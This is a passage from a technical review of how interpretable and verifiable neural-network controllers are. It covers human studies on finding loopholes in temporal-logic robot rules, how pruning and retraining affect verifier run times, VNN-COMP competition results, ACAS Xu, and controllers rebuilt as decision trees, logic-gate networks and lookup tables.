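The researchers had used the visible weights to design this test, since a fixed price per bathroom made it obvious which flats the model would misprice. Transparency therefore helped them find the model's faults, even though it hindered the people using the model. It could likewise help an engineer look for faults in a controller before it goes into service, but hinder an operator watching it at work.

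### Looking for loopholes in a robot's rules

Catching unsafe behaviour is harder than predicting one action, because the reader has to consider everything the robot might do. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, tested this with signal temporal logic (STL), a formal language for rules about what must happen throughout a stated period or at some point within it. Researchers often call robot rules in such languages interpretable. Siu and colleagues found 25 papers that made this claim about temporal logic, none of which had tested it on people.

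Their participants judged whether a set of rules guaranteed that a robot would win a game of capture the flag on a grid. Suppose the rules are "bring the flag home by step 30" and "stay two squares away from opponents until step 20". These sensible-looking rules still allow the robot to run into an opponent at step 25. The participant has to notice that such a path exists, even if most permitted paths are safe.

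The 62 participants judged 30 cases each and were right 45% of the time, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Guessing among the three possible answers would give about 33%. Participants tended to approve whatever rules they saw, so they were usually right when the rules guaranteed a win but wrong more often than right when the rules allowed a loss.

Whether the rules were shown as formulas, English text or decision trees had no significant effect on how well people did, although they tended to prefer the text. The complexity of the rules had no significant effect either, but the longest set had only 49 symbols, so this is weak evidence about large specifications.

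Thirteen participants were familiar with formal methods, the field that develops such languages. Participants with greater familiarity scored somewhat higher, but these 13 were just as confident when they were wrong as when they were right. This is also a problem for formal verification, because a proof that a controller obeys a rule is of little use if the person who approved the rule overlooked a loophole.

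Hurley, Paleja and colleagues' *STL* (2024) tried to improve people's performance by making them work through examples. Two groups had to draw three permitted paths on which the robot won before approving a set of rules, or one permitted path on which it lost before rejecting them. Only one of these groups received feedback on whether its paths obeyed the rules. A control group drew no paths.

Hurley and colleagues excluded 12 of the 55 participants from this analysis, four who had to think aloud and eight who had given up on the task. The others were right 65% of the time on average. This can't be compared directly with the earlier 45%, because there were now only two possible answers and guessing would give 50%. The control group scored 62%, and the groups that drew paths scored 66% without feedback and 67% with it. These differences were not significant, although drawing paths roughly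 doubled the time people spent.

Many participants could follow the rules without finding the loophole. People who wrongly approved unsafe rules had usually drawn paths that obeyed them, but three winning paths do not show that every permitted path wins. One participant took a better approach by imagining that the robot was "suicidal" and looking for any way it could get caught.

### What recent studies test, and on whom

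Studies from 2025 and 2026 still mostly test prediction and trust. Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026), in *ReShap*, trained decision trees and linear models to imitate neural networks that play video games. They gave participants one of these simpler models and a situation from an Atari game, and asked what the model would do. Participants also watched clips of the original and simplified controllers and rated their trust in each from 1 to 5. *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (2025) describes the same two tasks, neither of which requires participants to find a fault.

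In *ReShap*, the simplified models for the Atari games take as input 16 features that convolutional layers compute from the screen. A person can therefore follow the calculation without knowing what the features represent, as with the 19-neuron driving controller.

*Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* (2026) comes closer to studying fault-finding. People watch demonstrations of a robot and then answer questions about new situations. Some groups also have to explain the robot's behaviour or work with a wrong example. The researchers still judge the teaching by how well people predict what the robot will do.

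In all these studies, most participants were online workers or volunteers from the general public, and the learned controllers in the test materials ran mainly in simulation. The closest any study came to analysing trained specialists as a group was with the 13 people familiar with formal methods, who checked rules that Siu and colleagues had prepared for the experiment. None of the studies gave control engineers a small and a large neural network with known faults and measured how many of the faults they found in each. Hurley and colleagues suggest testing people whose work involves finding loopholes, such as lawyers and compliance officers, and using software to generate borderline cases for them to inspect.

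## Verification time when a network is pruned, compressed or retrained

Kohler and colleagues found that verification time rose steeply with size among ReLU networks of 4 to 32 neurons, but those networks were small from the start. Engineers more often have a larger network that already works and want to know whether shrinking or retraining it will let a verifier finish. That depends on what they remove, because most verification time goes to certain neurons.

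### How a verifier works through a network

The property being checked gives a range for each input. From these ranges, the verifier calculates a range for every neuron, layer by layer. Suppose a network has two inputs, x1 and x2, which both lie between 0 and 0.1, and two neurons:

- Neuron A computes x1 − 2x2 + 0.5 before its ReLU. The lowest possible value is 0.3 (when x1 = 0 and x2 = 0.1) and the highest is 0.6 (when x1 = 0.1 and x2 = 0). The sum is always positive, so the ReLU passes it on unchanged. Neuron A is *stable*.
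- Neuron B computes x1 − 2x2, which lies between −0.2 and 0.1. Its ReLU is on for some inputs and off for others, so neuron B is *unstable*.

Now suppose the network outputs A − B, and the property is that the output is always at least 0.25. After the ReLUs, A lies between 0.3 and 0.6, and B between 0 and 0.1. Subtracting the highest B from the lowest A gives 0.2, so these ranges don't prove the property. In fact the output never falls below 0.3. The calculation combined the lowest A with the highest B, but these never occur together, because both neurons depend on x1 − 2x2.

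The verifier can get a better answer by splitting the problem into two cases:

- **B is off.** Then x1 − 2x2 is at most 0, so A lies between 0.3 and 0.5 and B is 0. The output is at least 0.3.
- **B is on.** Then x1 − 2x2 lies between 0 and 0.1, so A lies between 0.5 and 0.6 and B is at most 0.1. The output is at least 0.4.

Both cases satisfy the property, which proves it. Each further unstable neuron can double the number of cases.

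Linear bound propagation often avoids the split by carrying formulas through the network instead of ranges. If s = x1 − 2x2, the straight line joining the two ends of B's ReLU is (s + 0.2)/3, which is never below the ReLU. So A − B is at least s + 0.5 − (s + 0.2)/3. The lowest value of that formula is 0.3, which proves the property in one step. The line lies above the ReLU between those ends, by about 0.067 at s = 0. In a network with hundreds of unstable neurons, gaps like this add up until the verifier has to split cases.

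*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that the best tools, such as α,β-CROWN, now use graphics processors to combine linear bounds with splitting. A *complete* verifier keeps searching until it has an answer or runs out of time, while an *incomplete* one calculates bounds without an exhaustive search and returns "unknown" if they are too loose.

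Deleting a neuron removes a possible split, while deleting a weight saves a multiplication and narrows the range of the neuron it feeds. If all inputs vary by the same amount, the width of the neuron's range is that amount times the sum of the absolute values of its weights. For neuron B, this is 0.1 × (1 + 2) = 0.3. Setting the weight on x1 to zero narrows the range to 0.2 and makes B stable, since −2x2 is never positive. In a neuron with hundreds of weights, deleting the smallest ones narrows the range much less.

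### Removing weights or removing neurons

Guidotti, Leofante and colleagues (2020), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, compared the two kinds of pruning on image classifiers rather than controllers. The networks sorted 28-by-28-pixel pictures of handwritten digits or items of clothing into ten classes. One network had 112 hidden neurons in three layers and the other had 224.

For weight pruning, the group trained a network, set the smallest 50%, 70% or 90% of its weights to zero, and trained it again to recover accuracy. For neuron pruning, they gave every neuron a scaling factor and penalised large factors during training. They then deleted the neurons with the smallest factors and retrained the rest. The mildest version deleted about a quarter of the neurons and the harshest about four fifths.

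Three complete verifiers (Marabou, MIPVerify and ERAN) had ten minutes per problem to determine whether changing the pixels of one image by up to 0.1 could change the network's classification. The table shows how many problems they solved for the digit classifiers, with the highest level of each kind of pruning.

| Network | Hidden neurons | Weights | Marabou (of 19) | MIPVerify (of 20) | ERAN (of 20) |
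|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller, original | 112 | 52,896 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Smaller, weights pruned | 112 | 5,290 | 8 | 5 | 14 |
| Smaller, neurons pruned | 27 | 9,624 | 18 | 16 | 20 |
| Larger, original | 224 | 110,912 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Larger, weights pruned | 224 | 11,091 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Larger, neurons pruned | 44 | 19,256 | 18 | 14 | 19 |

Pruning neurons helped more than pruning weights, even though it left nearly twice as many weights. Guidotti and colleagues attribute this to how the three tools work. Each translates the network into variables and constraints, with extra ones for every ReLU that might switch. Zeroing weights simplifies the arithmetic but leaves most of those variables in place. In the log files from MIPVerify's solver, the problems for neuron-pruned networks had less than a quarter as many integer variables as those for weight-pruned networks, which supports this explanation.

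Guidotti and colleagues then ran ERAN in its incomplete mode, which only calculates bounds. Weight pruning now gave a shorter time than neuron pruning in 8 of 12 comparisons. For the smaller digit classifier, the average time fell from 2.12 seconds to 0.23 with weight pruning and to 0.40 with neuron pruning. Without case splitting, most of the work is multiplication, and the weight-pruned networks have fewer weights to multiply. So which kind of pruning shortens verification more depends on whether the verifier has to split cases.

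Neuron pruning also made the classifiers less accurate. On digits, the smaller network's accuracy fell from 98.2% to 95.1%, so it made 2.7 times as many errors, while weight pruning left accuracy at 98.2%. When only half of the neurons were deleted, accuracy was 97.5% and ERAN still solved 17 of the 20 problems. But when half of the larger network's neurons were deleted, ERAN solved only one problem and the other tools solved none.

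Very sparse networks also caused numerical errors. In some runs, Marabou stopped immediately and reported that no counterexample existed, and MIPVerify returned "not a number" instead of a result. Guidotti and colleagues counted these runs as unsolved. MIPVerify's developers confirmed that the sparse networks had made its solver numerically unstable. An engineer who trusted Marabou's immediate answers could have accepted a false proof.

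### Optimising a network for the verifier

Both methods in that experiment choose what to delete without considering the effect on the verifier. Baninajjar, Rezine and Aminifar (2024), in *VNN*, tested whether this matters on nine networks that other researchers had made from the same digit classifier by deleting the smallest 10% to 90% of the weights in each layer. A bounds-based verifier could prove no more about the pruned networks than about the original, probably because the smallest weights contribute least to the width of each neuron's range, so deleting them barely tightens the bounds.

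Baninajjar and colleagues instead adjusted all the weights of a trained network, one layer at a time. For each layer, a linear program looks for new weights and biases whose absolute values have the smallest possible sum. On a set of validation examples, the new weights must satisfy three conditions:

- Every neuron stays on or off, as it was before.
- The layer's outputs stay within a chosen distance of their old values.
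- The network still gives the correct answer.

Minimising the sum of the weights' absolute values sets many weights to exactly zero and shrinks others. It also directly narrows the ranges that the verifier calculates. The optimisation took between 40 seconds and about 10 minutes for digit classifiers with 100 to 1,600 hidden neurons.

One of these classifiers had five hidden layers of 100 neurons. When pixels could change by up to 0.02, ERAN proved the original network robust on 13.5% of test images, meaning that no such change could alter its answer, and the optimised network robust on 74.5%. The average time per image fell from 2.3 to 1.6 seconds. With a second tool, SafeDeep, it fell from 36 to 13 seconds.

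Baninajjar and colleagues describe their networks as up to 46 times more "verification-friendly" than networks pruned by deleting small weights. This ratio compares how many inputs a verifier could prove robust, not how long it took. It becomes very large when the verifier proves robustness for almost no inputs on the comparison network. For example, the largest improvement over an original network was 76-fold, because the verifier proved robustness for 76 of 200 images instead of one.

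A higher count can also mean that the optimised network is more robust, rather than easier to analyse. To distinguish these explanations, Baninajjar and colleagues ran the complete verifier Marabou on a classifier with two layers of 50 neurons. They gave Marabou ten minutes for each of 1,800 questions about whether an image could be mistaken for a particular wrong digit.

| Result | Original network | Optimised network |
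|---|---|---|
| Proved robust | 41 | 1,237 |
| Counterexample found | 805 | 275 |
| Out of time | 954 | 288 |

Marabou ran out of time much less often on the optimised network than on the original. The optimisation also changed the network's behaviour for the better, since for 269 questions Marabou found a counterexample in the original and proved that the optimised network had none. For another 261 questions, it found a counterexample in the original but ran out of time on the optimised network.

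The group's other tests used classifiers that detect epileptic seizures from brain signals or irregular heartbeats from heart signals. The largest ratios over pruning small weights were 19 and 27. For seizures, the optimised networks were slightly less accurate than the originals (82.5% against 85.7%). Deleting small weights to reach the same sparsity reduced accuracy much more, to 68.4%.

A designer can also encourage stable neurons during training. If l and u are the lowest and highest values a neuron can take before its ReLU, their product is negative exactly when the neuron is unstable. For neuron A it is 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18, and for neuron B it is −0.2 × 0.1 = −0.02. In *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability*, Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues (2019) added a term to the training objective that favours a positive product. They trained image classifiers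 and measured the effects of sparsity and stability separately. Sparsity alone made some previously intractable verification problems tractable, and adding stability made verification a further 4 to 13 times faster.

Making stable neurons unstable makes verification harder, even when the network's output stays the same. Neuron A always outputs a value z between 0.3 and 0.6. The formula ReLU(z − 0.45) − ReLU(0.45 − z) + 0.45 gives exactly the same value, but both of its ReLUs are unstable. A tool called Relusplitter makes stable neurons unstable in roughly this way, and Kaulen and colleagues describe a set of competition problems made by applying it to older ones. The best verifier solved 78% of the set and the next best 35%. Networks that behave identically can therefore differ greatly in how hard they are to verify, so an engineer cannot judge the difficulty from a controller's behaviour.

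### Smaller stand-ins for a controller

For controllers, researchers have mainly tried replacing the whole network with something smaller. *Safety Verification of Neural Network Control Systems* (Xiang and Shao, 2023) uses a small network only for the proof, while the original continues to control the plant. In its example, the original is an adaptive cruise controller with five layers of 20 neurons, and the small network has two layers of five neurons. The controller has five inputs, including the car's own speed and the distance to the car in front.

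A proof about the stand-in applies to the original only if an engineer knows how far apart their outputs can be. Xiang and Shao join the two networks side by side into one, with a final layer that subtracts one output from the other. A verification tool then calculates ρ, the largest possible difference over the whole set of inputs. In the example, ρ was 1.0234, in the same units as the acceleration command.

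The safety check considers the three seconds after the car in front brakes hard. The controller acts every 0.01 seconds, so this takes 300 steps. At each step, the method:

1. calculates the range of commands that the small network could give
2. widens that range to allow for the difference between the networks
3. works out every position and speed the two cars could then reach

The calculation took 12.355 seconds with the original network and 1.099 seconds with the stand-in. The method takes ρ as given, so the 1.099 seconds exclude the time needed to compute ρ once. That extra time matters less when the calculation has many steps, because the tool analyses the original network once instead of 300 times.

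The second step contains a mistake, because Xiang and Shao widen the range by ρ/2 in each direction when their own definition of ρ requires the full ρ. If the small network always outputs 0 and the original always outputs 1, then ρ is 1, and widening by half gives a range from −0.5 to 0.5, which excludes the original's output. The method works with the full ρ, but the safety result for the cruise controller would need recalculating. Widening by about 1 instead of 0.5 at every step would make the reachable set larger and the property harder to prove, though the time saved should be about the same.

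Dey, Gangopadhyay and colleagues (2024), in *MAGNets*, replace the controller with several small networks. They train a controller with a narrow extra layer just before the output. Then, for each neuron in that layer, they train a separate network of at most 16 hidden neurons to imitate it. A linear formula for each action combines these networks' outputs. In the Mountain Car task, for example, four small networks replace one network of 128 neurons, and each action's score is a weighted sum of their four outputs plus a constant.

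Across 16 simulated control tasks, the groups of small networks had on average 11% as many parameters as the originals. They earned similar rewards on most tasks, but 25% less in Acrobot, which involves swinging up a two-part pendulum. The reduction in parameters was smallest for a simulated humanoid. Its eight small networks each need connections to all 376 inputs, so together they had 44% as many parameters as the original.

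To verify the Mountain Car controller, Dey and colleagues divided the positions and speeds into 252 rectangles. The tool Sherlock calculated the range of each small network's output in each rectangle, and they used these ranges to work out which actions were possible. Some rectangles allowed several actions and had to be divided further. Part of this uncertainty may come from analysing the networks separately, which ignores how their outputs vary together, as in the first calculation of A − B. The conclusions still hold, but the tool may have to check more rectangles than it would for a single network.

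Dey and colleagues do not report how long the original controllers would have taken to verify, so their results do not show that splitting a controller saves time. They note that verification tools rarely handle more than 300 to 400 neurons, but their original controllers had only 64 to 256.

### The size of network that verifiers can handle

That limit is out of date. The yearly competition VNN-COMP is a better guide to what verifiers can do, because all the tools are run on the same problems, on hardware of equal cost. The networks in the 2025 competition ranged from about 100 parameters to 138 million. The table shows some of the results.

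| Problem set | Parameters | Inputs | Solved by the best tool | Tools that solved everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stability of a drone controller | 275 | 6 | 80 of 80 | 1 |
| Safety certificates for control tasks | 1,000–4,000 | 2–6 | 12 of 12 | 1 |
| ACAS Xu (aircraft collision avoidance) | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 | 3 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 125 of 200 | 0 |
| TinyImageNet image classifier | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 175 of 200 | 0 |
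| VGGNet-16 image classifier | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 of 18 | 1 |

The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard these networks are to verify. Every problem on the largest network was solved, partly because some of its properties let only a few pixels change, which leaves most neurons stable. The vision transformers are about 1,800 times smaller, but the best tool failed on more than a third of their problems. Transformers contain operations that are much harder to bound than a ReLU.

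Only α,β-CROWN solved any of the problems in the 275-parameter set, which concerns a controller. This is weak evidence about the other tools, since most of them did not enter and the α,β-CROWN team had proposed the problems. The safety certificates are a better comparison because six tools attempted them. Their networks have at most about 4,000 parameters, but the second-best tool solved only 10 of the 12 problems. Each problem covers the entire range of states and combines the controller with the plant's equations, whereas an image problem covers only small changes to one picture.

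The competition also included networks that encode 3-SAT puzzles, the construction used in the NP-completeness proof. Three tools solved all 100 problems, which had up to 100 true-or-false statements each, so a class of problems that is hard in theory can contain many cases that tools solve in practice.

Some results were also wrong. In one set of 50 properties, all of which had hard-to-find counterexamples, NeuralSAT reported 12 as proved and CORA reported 18. An engineer who relies on a proof of a controller's safety should therefore confirm it with a second tool, which is easier if the controller is simple enough for several tools to handle.

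Ladner and colleagues describe the scoring rules of VNN-COMP. Wooding (2026), in *VNN-COMP'26 Call for Participation*, announced the competition's next edition for July 2026 in Lisbon.

### ACAS Xu and the lookup table it replaced

The ACAS Xu networks are the best-known example of a smaller controller that was harder to verify than the larger one it replaced. The system originally stored its advice to aircraft in a lookup table. Katz and colleagues give its size as about 2 gigabytes, which was a problem for the aircraft's certified hardware. The 45 neural networks that replaced the table need less than 3 megabytes and have 13,305 weights and biases each.

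A program can check a lookup table by reading it. To prove that the system always gives "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is far away, the program checks that this advice has the best score in every entry for distant aircraft. If the system interpolates linearly between entries, the advice also has the best score between them. The check takes time proportional to the table's size and requires no special tools.

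The ACAS Xu networks have no table entries to read. They accept any combination of distance, angles and speeds, and proving the same property means reasoning about 300 ReLUs. Katz and colleagues developed their verifier, Reluplex, largely to do this. According to Kaulen and colleagues, verification originally took anywhere from seconds to days, and on some problems it never finished. By 2025, three tools could solve all 186 ACAS Xu problems, spending less than two minutes on each. The networks had not changed, so the improvement came entirely from better software and hardware.

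Lahav and Katz (2021), in *Pruning and Slicing Neural Networks using Formal Verification*, used a verifier to find neurons they could remove from these networks without changing the output. Over the whole range of inputs, only 4.2% of neurons were provably always on or always off. The designers had deliberately kept the networks small, which may explain why so few neurons were redundant.

Lahav and Katz also tried removing neurons that were almost stable, replacing each with a straight line close to its ReLU. If a neuron's sum lies between l and u, the best line is wrong by at most −l·u / (2(u − l)), which is 0.033 for neuron B. In ACAS Xu, allowing an error of 0.01 per neuron raised the share of removable neurons to only 4.9%, while the guaranteed limit on the output error grew to 525. Lahav and Katz say the true error is probably far smaller. Xiang and Shao's method avoids this build-up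 by comparing the outputs of the two networks directly.

The results were very different for small parts of the input range. Lahav and Katz divided the range of each of the five inputs into eight parts, giving 32,768 regions. In an average region, a quick check found that 67% of the neurons were always on or always off. With slower methods, tested on 50 of the regions, they could remove 82.5% of the neurons without changing which advice had the best score. They could remove every neuron in some regions, leaving a single linear formula, but only 58% in another.

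Pruning or stability training that works well for image classifiers may help less with controllers. Most neurons in a classifier may be stable when the property covers only tiny changes to one picture. A safety property for a controller often covers a large part of its input range, where many more neurons can switch. None of these experiments tested whether the methods help less with controllers.

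Dividing the inputs makes each network smaller but the whole controller larger. Even if every region needed only a linear formula, with 25 weights and 5 biases, the 32,768 formulas would contain 983,040 numbers, compared with 13,305 in the original network. The controller would again be a large table, which a program could check one entry at a time.

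## Controllers rebuilt as trees, logic circuits or linear pieces

An engineer can also restrict the kind of computation a controller performs and let its size grow. A decision tree, a circuit of logic gates or a set of linear formulas may be larger than the network it replaces, but a proof tool can represent each exactly, with no ReLUs to approximate. Engineers usually train such a controller to imitate a network that already works.

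### Teaching a tree which mistakes matter

*Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) introduced VIPER, an algorithm that trains a decision tree to imitate a network. VIPER extends the imitation-learning method DAgger, which counts every wrong action equally, so a tree can use up many branches on states where the choice hardly matters. VIPER avoids this by using Q-values, which estimate the total reward from taking an action in a given state and then following the network.

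Each round of the algorithm has four steps:

1. Run the latest tree (or the network, in the first round) and record the states it visits, together with the action the network would take in each.
2. Add these examples to the ones from earlier rounds.
3. Draw a training set from the whole collection. The chance of drawing an example is proportional to the gap between the state's value under the network and the Q-value of its worst action.
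4. Fit a new tree to this training set with a standard method.

After the last round, VIPER keeps the tree that does best in a separate test.

Suppose the task is to balance a pole on a cart. When the pole is nearly upright, the best action might have a Q-value of 180 and the worst 179, which gives a weight of 1. When the pole is about to fall, the values might be 180 and 20, which gives a weight of 160. Step 3 draws the second state 160 times as often as the first, so the new tree is much more likely to choose the right action in that state.

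The weighting made the trees about a tenth of the size. For a perfect score on Atari Pong, VIPER needed a tree with 769 nodes and DAgger needed one with 7,967. Bastani and colleagues also prove a performance guarantee for this kind of weighting, but it relies on a condition on the training problem that trees do not meet, so the evidence that the method works for trees comes from the experiments.

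### Proofs for Pong and cart-pole

Bastani and colleagues had no equations of motion for Atari Pong, so they could not prove that the tree wins. Instead, they measured its robustness, which is how far the inputs can move from a given state before the tree chooses a different action. They computed this exactly by solving a small linear program for each leaf, which took just under 2.9 seconds for each of five states. On a neural network for the same game, the early verifier Reluplex took between 12 and 649 seconds for four of the states and timed out after an hour on the fifth. But the tree had not learned from that network, so the two controllers differed in behaviour as well as in form.

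For a simplified Pong, in which a wall replaces the opponent, the researchers had the equations of motion. To prove that a tree with 31 nodes never misses the ball, it is enough to show that a ball starting in the upper half of the screen always returns there within 40 steps, because the same argument then applies again. The tree and the ball's motion are both piecewise linear, so Z3, a general logic solver, could check every starting state at once.

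Z3 found that when the ball started near the edge of the screen, the paddle could swing back and forth and miss it. By examining this counterexample, Bastani and colleagues found a region where the tree chose a clearly bad action, and they fixed the tree by adding one test at the top. Lengthening the paddle from 8 units to 9 also solved the problem. With either change, Z3 proved in under five seconds that the controller never loses. The tree's readable form also let the researchers correct the fault by hand, without retraining.

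On cart-pole, a tree with a single test earned the maximum reward. The Z3 solver proved in 1.5 seconds that the tree keeps the pole up, but only for the first ten steps and under a linear approximation of the equations of motion.

The group also tried to prove stability, meaning that the cart and pole settle back to rest. Neither the tree nor the network it imitated was stable, because the reward only required the pole not to fall. The group therefore trained another tree to imitate a conventional control method that works from the system's equations. The proof for this tree covers starting states in which every variable is within 0.03 of zero. It concerns only the linear formula in one leaf and assumes that the system never enters another leaf as it returns to balance. The result is therefore not evidence about trees that imitate networks.

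### What a proof about the copy covers

In the simplified Pong, the tree missed the ball in a case where the original network did not, though Bastani and colleagues could not rule out other faults in the network. A tree can also satisfy a property that the network violates in some state where the two disagree. Tian, Zhi and colleagues point out in *Boosting Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning via Piece-wise Linear Decision Neural Networks* (2023) that extracting a tree in this way does not guarantee that it is equivalent to the network.

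A proof about the tree therefore applies to a real system only if the tree controls it. The network is then used only to train the tree, and any performance lost in copying is also lost in the real system. This loss can be small. On the HalfCheetah task, VIPER's tree earned a reward of 4,014 compared with the network's 4,189, although it needed 9,757 nodes.

If the network stays in control, someone has to bound the difference between its outputs and those of the rebuilt version, as Xiang and Shao did for their cruise controller. Their method suits outputs such as acceleration, where a small difference usually has a small effect. It is much less useful when the controller chooses between pushing left and pushing right, because any disagreement reverses the action.

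### Converting a network without changing it

Chang, Dahlin and colleagues (2023), in *Exact and Cost-Effective Automated Transformation of Neural Network Controllers*, avoid this problem by converting a ReLU network into a tree that chooses the same action for every input. An engineer can then verify the tree and run the network. Each test in the tree compares a weighted sum of the inputs with a threshold. The algorithm builds the tree from the top down and applies these rules at each point:

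1. If some ReLU can be either on or off for the inputs that reach this point, split on that ReLU.
2. If every ReLU is fixed but more than one action could have the highest score, split on the difference between two scores.
3. Otherwise, stop and record the action.

Linear programs check which cases are possible, so the tree has no branches that no input can reach.

In one example, the network has a single ReLU and gives three actions the scores 0.001, 0 and ReLU(x). The algorithm first splits at x = 0. Below zero, the scores are 0.001, 0 and 0, so the first action has the highest score. Above zero, the third score equals x, so a second split at x = 0.001 separates the first action from the third. A solver can describe the tree using only x and the action, whereas the network also requires a variable for the ReLU's output and a choice between its two cases.

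The tree's size grows polynomially with the network's width, but the exponent increases with the number of inputs and layers, as it does in the bounds on the number of linear regions. The trees accordingly grew faster for CartPole, which has four inputs, than for Mountain Car, which has two, but every conversion took less than a minute.

For Mountain Car, the solver checked whether the car reaches the flag within 200 steps after starting at rest between −0.11 and −0.10, a narrow strip outside the usual starting positions. It split the run into short stages and estimated the set of states the car could reach after each. Verifying the tree was up to 21 times as fast as verifying the network. For CartPole, over 25 steps, it was up to twice as fast. The tree's advantage was larger over networks with more layers.

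The tree and the network compute the same function, so the time saved must come from how that function is represented to the solver. The conversion determines once which combinations of neurons can be active together, whereas a solver given the network probably has to recompute much of this at every stage.

The speed-up might be smaller with a dedicated verifier such as α,β-CROWN, which already uses bounds to skip many impossible cases. Chang and colleagues used their own general-purpose solver and left a fuller comparison with the leading verification tools to future work. Long runs were also still hard to check as a single formula after the conversion. On Mountain Car, the solver took more than 60,000 seconds for runs longer than 38 steps with a one-neuron network and 64 steps with the equivalent three-leaf tree.

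### Trees with 1,800 tests

A decision tree that a verifier can handle can be far too large for a person to understand. In *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, Farooq and Iqbal (2026) trained trees to imitate the networks that control a team of simulated drones. The drones move on a 20-by-20 grid, look for three targets and send each other messages from a vocabulary of 128 codes. For a team of five, the trees were 15 tests deep and had about 1,800 tests per drone.

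The trees chose the same action as the networks in 78.2% of cases when given only the drones' 14 raw observations. Adding 50 hand-designed features, such as the distance to the nearest target, raised this to 97.9%.

Farooq and Iqbal translated the trees into a model for PRISM, a tool that calculates the probability of events in a system with random elements. They checked 18 properties, each with a required probability, and the team of five drones met 16 of them, including all five safety properties. For example, the estimated chance of a collision was 0.3%, below the 1% limit. The team missed the other two because its chance of capturing all three targets was 43.8%, below the required 50%, and it did not divide its roles as clearly as required. The calculation took 52 minutes for five drones and nearly four hours for seven.

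These results are weaker than a proof about the trees. Farooq and Iqbal kept the problem manageable by analysing the drones in pairs, describing the rest of the team with statistics from 1,000 simulated runs, and adding up the collision risks of all the pairs. They acknowledge that this does not give a guaranteed upper limit on the collision risk. They estimate that errors in the statistics could add at most 1.68 percentage points for seven drones, and write that the total would stay below the 1% limit. But the 1.68 points alone exceed that limit, before adding the estimated risk of 0.41%.

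Only experiments support applying the trees' results to the networks. At 97.9% fidelity, if disagreements were independent, a drone's network would depart from its tree at least once in about 99% of full-length, 200-step episodes. Farooq and Iqbal derive a worst-case limit on the networks' collision risk by adding the disagreement rate for every step to the trees' risk. The result is 4.2, which they acknowledge is vacuous, since no probability can exceed 1. They therefore ran the networks for 10,000 episodes and found collisions in 0.2%. The safety figures they compared differed by at most 0.6 percentage points between trees and networks, but the chance of capturing all the targets differed by 4.4 points. These simulations are useful evidence, but engineers could have run them without building any trees.

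A person could follow one decision, which takes at most 15 tests, much as participants did in the study by Paleja and colleagues. Reading a whole tree is harder, and a team of five drones has about 9,000 tests in total. Some tests also involve message codes that the drones developed during training, and someone would have to work out what these mean.

Farooq and Iqbal say the full trees are meant for verification. For human auditors, they suggest extracting parts with 8 to 15 nodes that lead to collision-prone leaves. Such an extract could show an engineer how a known danger arises, but the engineer would still need PRISM to check the other 1,785 or so tests for other dangers.

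### Logic gates in place of neurons

*Logic Gate Neural Networks are Good for Verification* (Kresse, Yu and colleagues, 2025) studies networks made entirely of logic gates. Each gate takes two bits and outputs one, using one of 16 possible functions, such as AND. The wiring is random and stays fixed. During training, each gate is a weighted blend of all 16 functions, so gradient descent can adjust the weights. Afterwards, each gate keeps only one function.

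The network takes in a number as a row of bits, each showing whether the number has reached a certain threshold. With thresholds at 10, 20 and 30, the number 25 becomes 1, 1, 0. Each class has its own block of output gates, and the network picks the class whose block outputs the most 1s. That class's share of all the 1s serves as a confidence score.

Such a network is already a logical formula, so engineers can give it directly to a SAT solver, a program that looks for true-or-false values satisfying a list of clauses. An AND gate with inputs a and b and output c becomes three clauses:

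- not c, or a
- not c, or b
- c, or not a, or not b

All three hold exactly when c equals "a and b". The solver needs no approximation and makes no rounding errors. The problem is still NP-complete in general, as it is for quantised networks.

Kresse and colleagues tested classifiers for tables of personal data, such as records of credit applicants. One property they checked was fairness: if two people differ only in a sensitive attribute such as ethnicity, and the network is sufficiently confident about one of them, it must put both in the same class. The query contains two copies of the circuit, one for each person, and the solver searches for a pair that breaks this rule. If it proves that no such pair exists, the rule holds for all possible people. The researchers repeated the query to find the lowest confidence at which the rule holds.

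The networks had three layers of 50 to 300 gates each, and the time limit was eight hours. The solver finished for every network on four of the five data sets. On the fifth, German Credit, it generally ran out of time when the layers had more than 100 gates. For gender, it finished for only one network with 150 gates per layer and for none of the larger ones. On COMPAS, another of the data sets, each query at a fixed confidence took less than ten seconds for one network with 300 gates per layer. COMPAS has eight input features and German Credit has 16, and Kresse and colleagues suggest that the number of inputs, especially numerical ones, affects the solving time.

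Solving time also depends on where the gates are. In networks for a data set about income, adding gates to the output layer made solving much slower, while adding the same number to the earlier layers slowed it only a little. The output layer determines how many bits the solver has to count and compare. A designer who wanted quick proofs could therefore keep that layer small, with slightly lower accuracy (82.6% instead of 83.4% in this test).

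These experiments do not measure how much easier logic gates are to verify than ordinary neurons. Kresse and colleagues could not reproduce the solving times published for the most similar work on ordinary networks, so they left out a direct comparison. The tasks also involved no plant or sequence of actions, and the group names controllers as future work.

### Controllers made of lookup tables

Kresse and Lampert (2026) have since built controllers on the same principle in *Differentiable Weightless Controllers*. These controllers consist mainly of lookup tables, each of which takes six bits and stores one output bit for each of the 64 possible combinations. A standard controller has two layers of about 1,024 tables. Each input is converted into 63 bits, each showing whether the input exceeds a threshold, and training determines which bits each table receives. The number of 1s in a block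 of outputs sets the strength of one action.

The controllers matched ordinary networks on four of five simulated robots, including a humanoid with 376 inputs. On the fifth, the HalfCheetah, their median reward was about 7,500, compared with 11,500 for ordinary networks. Increasing the number of tables to 16,384 per layer raised their reward to more than 10,300. On a small reprogrammable chip, the standard versions of these controllers need two or three clock cycles and about two billionths of a joule per action.

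Their wiring shows which inputs cannot affect the action, because those inputs have no connections. In the humanoid controllers, this was true of about 100 of the 376 inputs on average. The inputs with the most connections measured the speed of the torso, and the reward depends heavily on forward speed. But a connection does not prove that an input matters, and Kresse and Lampert suspect that many connections contribute little. To know what the controller does with its inputs, a reader would have to interpret about 131,000 stored bits.

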